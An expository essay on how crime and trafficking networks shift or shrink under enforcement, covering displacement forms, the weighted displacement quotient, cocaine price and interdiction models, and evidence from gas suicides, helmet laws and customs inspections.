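# Displacement and adaptation of illicit networks under enforcement pressure

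## What displacement and adaptation are, and how they are measured

Displacement is a shift of illicit activity to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender because of enforcement. It can happen whenever police, customs officers or soldiers block one way of committing a crime and leave others open, and it can involve crimes as different as burglary, drug smuggling and terrorism.

A well-documented case of displacement occurred in the Philippines in 1990. The government was paying private firms to inspect goods from nine Asian countries before they left port, so that importers could not avoid duty by understating the goods' value. The inspectors skipped shipments declared at under $5,000, so importers split large consignments into small ones or declared a lower value. The government cut the threshold to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang,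 2008) compared what followed with imports from all other countries, which needed no inspection. Importers used the small-shipment trick less, but goods from the nine countries began to arrive through export processing zones, where no duty applied. The shift came to 2.7% of all imports from those countries. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance was unchanged. This does not prove that the reform achieved nothing, since a modest fall could be hidden by statistical noise.

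The net effect of enforcement pressure is how much of an activity it removes, rather than only moves or changes. It equals the activity prevented where the pressure was applied, minus what appeared elsewhere, plus any further reduction elsewhere.

### The forms displacement takes

The criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed five forms of displacement in 1976, and most later work still uses his list.

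- Place: a drug market moves a few streets away from a new patrol.
- Time: offenders wait out a foot patrol that they take to be temporary, a pattern that CREST, a British research centre on security threats, found in its review of the evidence.
- Target: after one property-marking scheme in the same review, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.
- Method: robbers who met new protective barriers tried sledgehammers, without much success, in an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police.
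- Type of offence: pickpockets who find busy streets under patrol may turn to shoplifting, to take the illustration in EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network.

Later writers added a sixth form, in which new offenders take the place of old ones. CREST's example is the port of Rotterdam, where port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security was tightened. They helped traffickers get around checks and passed on information and access cards. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls this replacement, and keeps "displacement" for changes that offenders themselves make in order to go on offending. The distinction is useful for understanding an individual burglar but matters less for a market. If police arrest a dealer and his customers buy from someone new, the volume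 of drugs sold is the same under either name, so the wider usage is more practical for networks.

Researchers know much more about some of these forms than others. CREST found 69 studies that tried to measure displacement after a deterrent measure. Of these, 38 reported signs of it, including 28 that found a change of place. Only one study found a change of target, two a change in the type of offence, and one a change of offender. Few researchers have looked for these other forms, so the low counts don't mean they are rare.

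Displacement also varies in how much harm it does, which a count of offences doesn't measure. The Center calls displacement "benign" when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. It is "malign" when the shift increases harm, for instance by moving crime onto more vulnerable people.

### Diffusion of benefits

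Enforcement can also reduce crime beyond the places, times or targets it was aimed at. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, gave this effect its standard name, diffusion of benefits. Earlier evaluators had repeatedly found it but called it a "halo", a "free bonus" or a "multiplier", without recognising that these were the same effect.

Clarke and Weisburd attribute reductions in crime beyond a measure's direct targets to what offenders believe. In what they call deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk of being caught. A bus company in the north of England fitted working cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras to another three, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The children responsible knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones. In discouragement, offenders decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort,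 even though the risk is unchanged. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the estate, presumably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it in any given home.

Both mechanisms depend on offenders being ignorant of the odds or having only a rough impression of them. An offender who tests the defences carefully and finds out which buses have cameras has less reason to avoid the others.

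### Choosing another option, or learning a new one

The Philippine importers did not invent anything. Export processing zones already existed, and using them was a matter of cost. Yang sets this out in a small model that shows when a switch pays. Let *T* be the total duty on a firm's imports and *s* the share that the firm smuggles. Smuggling saves *Ts* in duty. It costs *ks*² to run, since hiding a larger share gets disproportionately harder, plus a fixed amount *F* for things like front companies and cooperative suppliers. The firm does best with *s* = *T*/2*k*, which leaves it a profit of *T*²/4*k* − *F*. Now suppose that method 2 costs more to set up than method 1 but less to run. Comparing the two profits, the firm should switch when

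*T* > 2√[ *k*₁*k*₂(*F*₂ − *F*₁) / (*k*₁ − *k*₂) ]

Enforcement against method 1 raises *k*₁, which lowers the threshold on the right, so more firms find the switch worthwhile. Large importers of highly taxed goods cross that threshold first. Consistent with this, displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. The model also implies that enforcement can lead a firm to smuggle a larger share than it did at the start. This happens if method 2 is cheaper to run than method 1 was even before the crackdown. The firm had avoided method 2 only because of the setup cost, which enforcement made worth paying.

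Displaced offenders switch to another option already within reach, while adapting offenders learn a new one, such as a chemical variant of a banned drug or a new way of hiding a cargo. The boundary is blurry in practice (the robber with the sledgehammer could count as either), but the two have different consequences. Displaced offenders usually have to settle for a second choice. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, cite the criminologist John Eck's review of 33 studies, in which he concluded that displacement is least likely towards unfamiliar places, times, targets and behaviours. If that is right, the supply of familiar alternatives limits how much crime can be displaced, and adaptation loosens that limit by making more alternatives familiar.

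### The weighted displacement quotient

Most measurement concerns movement in space, and the best-known tool for it comes from Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. Their weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, uses crime counts from three areas before and after an operation. *A* is the target area. *B* is a buffer around it, where displaced crime would most likely turn up. *C* is a control area, which shows what crime was doing anyway. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

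WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

The ratio is the change in the buffer divided by the change in the target area, both measured relative to the same control area.

Suppose that crime in the target area falls from 100 offences to 60, that the buffer rises from 80 to 90, and that the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01, and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. The quotient is therefore −0.25, which means that a quarter of the reduction was displaced to the buffer. Police prevented 40 crimes in the target area, but 10 more occurred in the buffer, so the net effect is 30 crimes prevented.

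If the target and control figures stay as they are and only the buffer changes, the quotient runs as follows.

| Buffer, from 80 to | WDQ | Net crimes prevented | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.25 | 90 | Diffusion larger than the direct effect |
| 70 | 0.25 | 50 | Some diffusion of benefits |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| 90 | −0.25 | 30 | Some displacement, but a net gain |
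| 120 | −1 | 0 | Displacement cancels the gain |
| 130 | −1.25 | −10 | Worse than doing nothing |

Any value above 0 therefore means the benefits spread. A value between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the operation prevented. A value below −1 means more crime appeared in the buffer than disappeared from the target area.

The quotient depends heavily on the trend in the control area. If the target and buffer counts stay the same as in the first example but crime in the control area falls from 1,000 to 800, the target area would have been expected to drop to 80 without the operation, and the buffer to 64. The operation is then credited with preventing only 20 crimes, against 26 extra ones in the buffer. The quotient is −1.3, which means that displacement outweighs the crimes prevented, the opposite of the first example's result.

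The quotient is also meaningless if crime in the target area did not fall relative to the control, because there is then no gain for displacement to offset or diffusion to add to. Ratcliffe and Breen's evaluation of a seven-week patrol operation in Camden, New Jersey, includes two examples. During the operation, violent crime rose slightly in the target area, about as much as in the rest of the city, and fell by more than half in the buffer. The denominator was therefore almost zero and the quotient was −108.5, which would count as a disastrous result in the table. Vehicle crime fell by 44% across the city but by only 5% in the target area and 2% in the buffer. Relative to the city, both areas had got worse, so the numerator and denominator were both positive and the quotient was 2.3. Ratcliffe and Breen read this as diffusion of benefits, but this seems wrong, since the target area had no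 benefit to diffuse.

The quotient has no margin of error, and Ratcliffe and Breen recommend testing the underlying counts for statistical significance before calculating it. In the worked example, the rise of 10 could easily be due to chance. If offences happen independently, random variation alone gives the difference between two buffer counts of about this size a standard deviation of about 13. For this sort of reason, Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, treats the measure as descriptive, able to indicate possible displacement but not to establish its absolute size.

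### What a buffer cannot detect

Researchers rely partly on judgement to decide where to draw the buffer. Ratcliffe and Breen asked Camden's officers how far they thought a displaced offender would travel, then took account of a river, a park, some marshes and gang territories. Cahill drew two rings around public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, extending to 1,000 and 2,000 feet. A buffer that is too large takes in so much unrelated crime that displacement is hard to detect. If it is too small, displaced crime falls in the control area, which hides the displacement and makes the operation look more successful than it was.

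An example in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* shows how large this error can be. Crimes fall from 100 to 75 in a treated area and rise from 100 to 110 in the area next to it. An evaluator who uses the neighbouring area as a control concludes that crimes in the treated area would have risen to 110 without the intervention, and reports 35 crimes prevented. If the extra ten crimes had moved from the treated area, the true net reduction is 15. Diffusion biases the result the other way. When a university put cameras over its parking lots, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in a year to 65, and they fell just as much in the one lot that the cameras did not cover, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. An evaluator who used that lot as the control would have concluded that the cameras had no effect.

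Even a carefully drawn buffer detects only moves to nearby places, and only for the offences that the evaluator counts. It misses a smuggler who shifts to a port 500 kilometres away, or a burglar who takes up cheque fraud. If a burglar stays in the same streets but finds a new way into the houses, the count includes his crimes as burglaries that the operation failed to prevent and doesn't show that he has changed his method. EUCPN adds that the displaced crime may fall outside the district, or the field of work, of the police force that is measuring it. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who argues that "even total displacement would be undetectable" if some burglars turned to robbery, some to fraud and some to drug dealing, because each increase would disappear into the normal variation of crime rates.

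Evaluators have also tended to design their studies to detect the main effect of an intervention rather than displacement. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green (1995) used a policing experiment in Minneapolis to argue that the design choices that help a study detect its main effect leave it weak at detecting displacement. A count taken a few weeks after a crackdown is also too early to detect adaptation by offenders who need months to learn something new.

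Yang could follow the Philippine importers because the national statistics office held data on every shipment that passed through formal customs, including those sent by the alternative route. Few illicit trades leave such records. A buffer study that finds no displacement is decent evidence about the surrounding streets, but much weaker evidence about a trafficking network with routes on several continents.

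### Three views of what pressure achieves

One view is that enforcement only moves the activity, because the demand and motives behind it remain. For drug production and trafficking, people call this the balloon effect. A second view is that enforcement mostly reduces the activity, because many offenders find the alternatives too unfamiliar, too risky or too much trouble. A third is that enforcement makes networks better at evading it, because the ones that survive have learned how.

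## The case that enforcement only moves the trade

Economists who study drug policy, especially Peter Reuter of the University of Maryland, have made the most careful case that enforcement only moves the trade. They argue that customers still want the drug after a seizure or an arrest, that traffickers can replace the load and the courier cheaply, and that closing one route makes opening another more profitable. In an established market, extra enforcement then changes where the drug travels and who carries it but has little effect on how much arrives.

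Caulkins and Reuter (2010) argue in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that prohibition with a modest level of policing keeps drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market. They are pessimistic about adding enforcement beyond that level.

### Enforcement as a tax

Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the "risks and prices" model in 1986. Drug dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. If police seize a third of all drugs year after year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilos for every kilo they want to sell and charge for the extra half-kilo. Dealers also want payment for danger, much as deep-sea divers earn more than builders on safer sites. In Caulkins and Reuter's hypothetical example, a dealer with a 50% chance of a prison term that he would accept only for $500,000 needs an extra $250,000 to make dealing worthwhile.

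Enforcement therefore acts like a tax and should reduce sales. The size of the reduction depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. The conventional estimate for cocaine is about −0.5. At that value, a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by 5% but raises total spending on the drug by about 4.5%. The extra revenue helps the trade pay for new routes and crews.

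Most of what a cocaine user pays covers costs that exist because the drug is illegal. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown for 1990, compensation for physical risk made up 33% of the retail price, compensation for the risk of prison 24%, and retail labour 13%. Importing accounted for 12%, seizures of drugs and assets for 8–11%, and the wholesale price in Colombia for only 1%. The figure for physical risk comes from Washington, DC, near the peak of its drug market, so it may be too high for other places and later years.

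The cost of importing also shows why a closed route attracts replacements. A courier company would carry a kilo of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50, whereas a kilo of cocaine gained about $13,500 in price on the way. If customs officers close one route, less cocaine reaches Miami and the price difference between the two cities widens. Anyone with another route can earn more until competitors arrive and bring the Miami price back down.

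Traffickers can replace lost workers just as easily in a market of this size. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that roughly 1 million Americans sell cocaine at retail in a year, or around 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. Police consider an operation large if it arrests a few hundred dealers at once, but that is only about a tenth of the dealers in an area that size. The remaining dealers can order more from their suppliers, so sales can hold steady without new recruits.

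### What a lost load costs

Cocaine costs much less when smugglers lose it than when users buy it. The table gives prices, adjusted to 100% purity, that Kilmer and Reuter published in 2009 and Caulkins and Reuter reproduce.

| Stage | Price per pure kilo | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm gate, Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export, Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
| Import, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
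| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 100% |

More than three-quarters of cocaine's final price is added after the ounce level. Caulkins and Reuter attribute this to sellers near the street spreading their risk over much less cocaine. For example, a smuggler might handle 500 kilos a year and a street dealer half a kilo. If the smuggler wants 100 times the dealer's income, he needs to add only a tenth as much to the price of each kilo, because he handles 1,000 times as much cocaine.

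A simple calculation shows what this means for interdiction. Take a kilo that costs $2,000 at export and sells for $100,000 on the street (both figures are illustrative). If interdictors seize a share *s* of what traffickers send, traffickers must send 1/(1 − *s*) kilos to land one. Each delivered kilo then costs

2,000 / (1 − *s*)

At a seizure rate of 20% this is $2,500, and at 40% it is $3,333. Doubling the seizure rate adds about $833, or 0.8% of the street value. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, consumption falls by about 0.4%. To raise the street price by 10% through replacement costs alone, interdictors would have to seize 84% of everything sent.

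The example assumes that dealers pass the extra $833 down the chain as a fixed sum. Caulkins and Reuter call this the additive model, and they aren't sure it is right. In the rival multiplicative model, a percentage rise in the import price produces the same percentage rise at every later stage, because costs such as theft by employees depend more on the drug's value than on its weight. If a landed kilo sells for $20,000, $833 is a 4.2% rise, and the street price rises by about $4,200, five times as much as in the additive model.

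Kilogram and retail prices of cocaine moved in proportion during the 1980s and early 1990s. But both were falling for most of that time, so something else, such as the growth of the industry, may have pushed both down. Caulkins and Reuter leave open whether changes in the kilogram price cause proportional changes in the retail price. This weakens the case against interdiction, because much of its arithmetic depends on the answer.

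Falling cocaine prices are weaker evidence for the pessimists than they first seem. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. But the estimated number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, and weaker demand would lower prices by itself. Caulkins and Reuter also cite an estimate by Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) that prices would have fallen even further without the tougher enforcement.

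Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, incarceration or seizure raises drug prices, even at the level of the market that enforcement targets. Their review doesn't rule out an effect, because few studies have tested the question directly and all the ones they reviewed had substantial problems.

### Smugglers who change routes

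The replacement-cost example ignores the possibility that smugglers will avoid a dangerous route. *Simulation of Adaptive Response* (Crawford, Reuter and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model of smuggling that includes this possibility. RAND, an American research institute, built the model for the US Department of Defense.

The cocaine version of the simulation has eleven routes: five by air, five by sea and one over land. Smugglers send about 500 loads of 250 kilos a year and must land about 128 tonnes. The chance of interdiction starts at 20% by air, 23% by sea and 10% by land. The land route is the safest but is expensive, because a person on foot can carry only about 50 kilos and smugglers have to split each load into five. Before each shipment, the simulated smugglers estimate the risk on every route from past losses, giving more weight to recent ones. They then choose a route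 at random, but are more likely to choose one that looks cheap.

In the simulation, the pay that crews demand also rises with the square of the perceived chance of interdiction. An air crew that wants $1.2 million at a 50% risk wants $192,000 at 20% and $768,000 at 40%. Raising the risk from 20% to 40% therefore adds about $2,300 a kilo on a 250-kilo load. This is well above the $833 for replacing lost drugs, so the simple example understates what interdiction costs smugglers. The increase is still small compared with a street value of $100,000 a kilo, unless the multiplicative model holds.

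Crawford and colleagues then raised the chance of interdiction in their model to 50% on some of the routes. Doing this on one fixed air route increased smugglers' costs by only 1.3%, because they learned to use other routes. Costs rose by 3.6% when the pressure was on one randomly chosen route, and by 38% when it was on five. In separate runs, the modellers let consumption respond to the price. Pressure on three random routes reduced cocaine consumption by less than 9%, and pressure on ten of the eleven routes reduced it by about 25%.

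Random pressure works better because smugglers can avoid a risk only if they know where it is. The same uncertainty protected the English buses that had no cameras. An agency that can't cover every route may therefore do better by being unpredictable than by guarding the busiest one.

The simulation also shows why the amount seized can be a misleading measure of interdiction. With pressure on five random routes, seizures rose from 32.5 to 58.3 tonnes, even though the modellers had fixed the amount that got through. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when American federal agencies' cocaine seizures rose from an estimated 1.7 tonnes in 1981 to 27.2 tonnes in 1986, while estimated consumption rose and the import price fell.

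In a later paper on the same model, *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993) concluded that more interdiction would substantially reduce American cocaine consumption only in exceptional circumstances. They argued that rough estimates of interdiction's effect tend to be too optimistic, partly because smugglers can always switch to small shipments over land. Smugglers' costs also don't rise in proportion to the share of routes under pressure, and some of those costs are unrelated to interdiction.

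The modellers built adaptation into the simulation, so it can't show that real smugglers adapt. It estimates how much adaptation would matter, using inputs that were partly educated guesses. Where they had no data, Crawford and colleagues generally chose the assumption most favourable to interdiction, which makes their pessimism about it more credible. But they also gave smugglers perfect recall of every past shipment and seizure, which exaggerates how well competing groups can track risk. They also limited smugglers to eleven existing routes, which understates their ability to adapt.

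### The dispute over cocaine prices

In 1997, Crane, Rivolo and Comfort of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, argued instead that interdiction had raised cocaine prices substantially and was a cost-effective way to reduce consumption. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) describes their method and explains why an expert committee rejected it.

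Crane and his colleagues built a price series from cocaine purchases by undercover agents, using the median price per pure gram in each batch of 100 purchases. They found that prices rose after eight major interdiction operations. They then fitted an exponential curve to the falling prices of 1983 to 1989 and extended it forward. They estimated that the price would have dropped to about $35 a gram without interdiction, but it stayed near $55, roughly 60% higher. With a price elasticity of −0.5, that implied 30% less consumption. Since the government was spending $1–2 billion a year on interdiction, they put the cost of each 1% cut in consumption at $30–60 million.

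They also argued that wholesale and retail prices move in proportion, as in the multiplicative model. The two sides therefore disagreed about both how well interdiction works and how price rises pass down the supply chain.

The committee's most damaging criticism is that nobody knows why cocaine prices fell about sixfold between 1983 and 1990, or why they then levelled off, so there is no basis for assuming that they would otherwise have kept falling to $35. The change in 1989 might have come from the Colombian government's campaign against the Medellín cartel, or from changes in demand or policing inside the United States. Even after a classified briefing, the committee could not find out how the researchers had chosen the eight operations. If they had called operations "major" because prices rose afterwards, the pattern would mean nothing. The price estimates also had no margins of error,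 so some of the smaller rises could be noise.

In 1995 Peru's air force began shooting down planes that carried coca base to Colombia, and American cocaine prices rose. But traffic on the air route had already been falling for more than two years, and the fall had sped up about six months before the shootings began. The street price returned to its earlier level after about a year, although the flights had not recovered by mid-1996. The displacement view predicts that the price will recover even if the route stays closed, though a drop in demand could produce the same pattern.

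Apart from the change in 1989, none of the price rises was large or lasted much more than a year. The National Research Council concluded that the effects were small and temporary even on the Institute's own reading of the data. The committee accepted that interdiction might have caused them, and its criticism doesn't prove that interdiction fails. Pessimists also lack a baseline for what cocaine would have cost without interdiction, so they can't use the long fall in its price to show that enforcement had no effect.

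### What the view predicts, and what would refute it

If the view is right, more interdiction on some routes into an established market should increase seizures, increase traffic on the other routes and perhaps raise prices briefly. Consumption should be close to its old level within a year or two.

To refute this case for a given market, researchers would have to select an instance of interdiction before looking at prices, then show that purity-adjusted retail prices stayed up for years afterward while consumption stayed down. They would also have to show that falling demand didn't explain the result and that supply by other routes didn't grow to match. Good evidence for the multiplicative model would also weaken the case, because each seizure would then cost users several times what the replacement-cost example implies.

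Routes change for many reasons, so evidence that traffic has moved is not enough to confirm this view. InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers organised crime in the Americas, reported that Reuter himself later called the balloon effect an oversimplification. He argued that data on cocaine flows and the intensity of interdiction are too poor to separate the effect of enforcement from that of corruption, geography or a shared language.

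Supporters of this view also accept that it has limits. In a small or new market, the same police effort puts each seller at much greater risk. If sales grow tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilo falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that enforcement has kept some drugs from ever becoming popular, but markets that never formed leave almost nothing to measure. Corruption may also matter. Kim and Tajima, in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, argue that walls and patrols can reduce smuggling where officials at the legal crossings are honest, but only divert it where officials collude with smugglers.

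Australia's heroin shortage of 2001 is probably the strongest evidence against the view that enforcement only moves the trade. The purity-adjusted price rose from $750 a gram in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and was still $1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible cause, though other researchers dispute this. Even if they are right, the result may not apply elsewhere, because Australia can defend its borders and smugglers have no land route to fall back on.

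## The case that blocked offenders mostly give up

Situational crime prevention is a school of criminology that tries to reduce crime by removing opportunities for it, with measures such as better locks and screens, instead of trying to change offenders' characters. Its supporters argue that many crimes happen because they are easy and tempting, and that if the easy crime disappears, most of the people who would have committed it do something legal instead, or offend less.

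Felson and Clarke (1998) illustrate this in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* with a supermarket that tightens its security. A casual shoplifter won't move to another supermarket unless it is just as convenient and cheap for ordinary shopping. He is even less likely to start stealing from his office, and very unlikely to start snatching groceries from pensioners.

### Why the second choice may not be good enough

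*Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) lists some of them: the number and accessibility of targets, the skill and equipment required, the need for violence, the likely cash yield and the risk of punishment. A broker who can no longer profit from insider trading is unlikely to take up mugging, which requires different skills and carries different risks. He might try another kind of fraud, or he might stop. Displacement is likely only when another crime serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort.

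Two crimes can look alike and still differ in these properties. When London Underground officials modified their ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, fake £1 coins began to appear, and the officials thought they had displaced the problem and made it worse. But the £1 fakes were harder to make. Any schoolboy could make a fake 50p by wrapping a 10p coin in foil, while a fake £1 took metalworking skill and equipment. The £1 fakes also turned up at stations where the 50p fakes had not. They never reached 3,500 a month, while the 50p fakes had approached 95,000, according to Felson and Clarke.

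A made-up example shows how much an unattractive second choice can matter. Suppose that 100 offenders each gain $100 a week from one kind of crime, after allowing for effort and risk, and that police block it completely. Their second-best crimes are worth between −$150 and $100 a week to them, spread evenly over that range. Stopping is worth zero, so the 60 who would lose by switching stop. The other 40 switch, but gain only about $50 a week each on average. The group's combined gain falls from $10,000 a week to $2,000, a drop of 80%, even though 40% of the offenders are still active.

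No offender in the example has a second choice worth more than $100, or he would already be committing that crime instead. This assumes that offenders know their options. Someone who finds a better method only because police forced him to look for one could end up better off.

### Suicide after the change in household gas

The school's most striking evidence concerns suicide. Its supporters use suicide as a hard test because people assume the motive is too strong for opportunity to matter. In the late 1950s about half the people who killed themselves in England and Wales used household gas, which contained carbon monoxide. During the 1960s suppliers began making gas from oil instead of coal, which made it less poisonous. From about 1968 they replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. The table uses annual figures from Felson and Clarke.

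| Year | Suicides by gas | By all other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | 2,368 | 3,346 | 5,714 |
| 1968 | 988 | 3,596 | 4,584 |
| 1975 | 23 | 3,670 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324. If all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, switching to other methods offset 14% of the fall in gas suicides.

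That percentage depends on the years compared. It is 25% if the period ends in 1977, and 39% if it runs from 1958 to 1975. The 39% figure is probably too high, since two-thirds of the rise in other methods came before 1963. In those five years other methods rose by 685 and gas suicides fell by only 269, so substitution can't explain most of the increase. Suicide was also rising in other European countries. But some substitution probably occurred. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups, and that in certain age and sex groups this rise appeared to offset the fall in gas suicides.

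The change of gas supply seemed to have less effect on total suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that other kinds of suicide were rising there at the same time for unrelated reasons. They may be right, but a critic could fairly reply that the same explanation could be used to dismiss almost any evidence of displacement.

The comparison covers every other method, so it includes any switch to an unexpected one. But it counts only deaths, and some people may have attempted suicide another way and survived, so the fall in deaths doesn't prove that all of them gave up the attempt. This hardly matters for saving lives, but it does matter for a theory about what blocked people do.

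### Motorcycle theft after the helmet fines

West Germany required riders of powerful motorcycles to wear helmets from 1976, and extended the rule to less powerful ones in 1978. Neither step affected thefts, because there was no penalty for riding without a helmet. In August 1980 the government introduced on-the-spot fines. A thief without a helmet would now attract attention as soon as he rode off, and thefts began to fall.

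Mayhew and colleagues looked for displacement to cars and bicycles, which they considered the most likely substitutes for someone who wanted a joyride or a way home. Felson and Clarke reproduce the figures.

| Year | Motorcycle thefts | Car thefts | Bicycle thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 78,543 | 453,850 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 72,170 | 376,946 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

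By 1986 motorcycle thefts had fallen by about 99,000, or 65%. Car thefts had risen by about 6,000, similar to their increase in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts had fallen by 57,000, though a change in insurance cover and better locks may account for some of that drop.

The early years look less favourable to this case. By 1982 motorcycle thefts had fallen by 18,000, but car thefts had risen by 14,000, offsetting most of that fall. Car thefts then dropped after 1983, even as motorcycle thefts fell further. If thieves had been switching to cars, car thefts should have kept rising. Bicycle thefts rose by 95,000 in the first two years, about five times the fall in motorcycle thefts, so something other than displacement must have caused most of that rise.

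Mayhew and colleagues did not check other substitutes. They considered whether a stranded youth might mug someone for the taxi fare, but dismissed the idea because mugging involves violence, confronting the victim and heavier penalties. They may well be right, but they can't use the theory they were testing as evidence for itself. All other forms of theft rose by 21% over the period, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million. They cite this to show that theft in general wasn't declining, but the increase of 400,000 is four times the fall in motorcycle thefts and could hide a good deal of displacement.

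Steering locks had a very different result in Britain, where manufacturers had to fit them to all new cars from the start of the 1970s. The share of stolen cars that were new fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed because thieves took older cars without locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gain, at least in the short run. Later, the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use.

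Choice-structuring properties explain well why the two cases differ. An older car is an almost perfect substitute for a new one, and older cars were common on the streets. The helmet fines affected nearly all motorcycles at once, so a thief had to switch to a different kind of vehicle or carry a helmet.

### Harmful and harmless displacement

Even when some crime moves, the result may be an improvement. Barr and Pease made this argument in 1990, using the distinction between benign and malign displacement. They preferred the word "deflection" because they thought authorities should steer crime away from the people and places it hurts most. Windle and Farrell note in *Popping the Balloon Effect* (2012) that Barr and Pease even counted a switch to legal activity as displacement; their example was a burglar who takes up mowing the lawn.

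Blocking offenders often reduces total harm even when some of them continue, because their new crimes would have to be much more harmful to offset the drop in number. In the example of the 100 offenders, 40 keep offending. If each commits as many crimes as before, total harm would rise only if each new crime did more than 2.5 times as much harm as an old one. If only 14% of the crime moved, each new crime would have to do about seven times as much harm.

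The case also depends on whose harm its defender counts. Windle and Farrell regard Thailand's near-elimination of opium growing as a success for the Thai government, whether or not growers abroad replaced the lost supply. That is reasonable if a government is judged on its own territory, but heroin users elsewhere may have noticed no change. Displacement can also increase harm within a country. Windle and Farrell cite Seccombe, who concluded in a 1995 study of Pakistan that efforts to reduce the opium supply had promoted more dangerous forms of drugs and encouraged corruption. They question whether those efforts caused the corruption or whether it was already a cause of the drug trade.

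### The objection to the balloon

The balloon metaphor assumes that the total amount of air stays the same, so any fall in trafficking in one place produces an equal rise elsewhere. Windle and Farrell object that this ignores the difficulty and expense of moving. Traffickers presumably chose their original location and methods because these were the best available, and a forced move takes time, money, and new contacts, routes and staff. Windle and Farrell expect some groups to fold, some to carry on at a lower level where they are more vulnerable to police, and the rest to reorganise with great difficulty and expense.

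Windle and Farrell therefore see displacement as a good sign, because it proves that enforcement can change what traffickers do. It does prove that, but traffickers also move when enforcement has no net effect, so movement alone can't show that total trafficking has fallen. And the costs that Windle and Farrell describe may be serious for a trafficker yet trivial for his customers, since smuggling makes up only a small part of the street price of cocaine.

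Windle and Farrell also suggest why the global drug trade has grown despite decades of enforcement. Growers have better seeds and irrigation, and the internet has spread knowledge of how to use them. Legal trade has expanded enormously, which gives smugglers more cargo to hide drugs in, and trade agreements have reduced border checks. These changes would have increased the drug trade anyway. Under their "containment hypothesis", enforcement has kept the trade much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

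The hypothesis is plausible but very hard to test because, as Windle and Farrell accept, nobody can know how large the trade would be without enforcement. Crane and his colleagues had the same problem when they tried to estimate what cocaine would have cost without interdiction. The trade could grow whether enforcement was containing it or failing completely, so growth can't show which is true.

Containment is also compatible with much of what Caulkins and Reuter believe, since they doubt only enforcement beyond a modest level. Windle and Farrell's argument is strongest as a defence of having drug enforcement at all, and offers much less support for expanding it.

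### From joyriders to trafficking firms

One objection to the gas and helmet cases is that they involve people acting alone, many on impulse, whereas a trafficking firm has money, staff and time. Mayhew and colleagues largely concede this. They expected the fines to have little effect on people who stole motorcycles for resale, since such a thief would bring a helmet, "a new tool of his trade". About a third of the thefts did continue, though the data don't show who committed them.

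Even professional offenders may settle for less. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* points out that bank robbers don't need a fixed income from crime and may rob less when robbery becomes harder. Felson and Clarke report that when Australian banks improved their security, bank robberies fell, with no sign of more robberies at shops, petrol stations or betting shops. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no rise in the other crimes that researchers thought might replace it. These crimes take planning, but the people who commit them rarely have a trafficking firm's resources.

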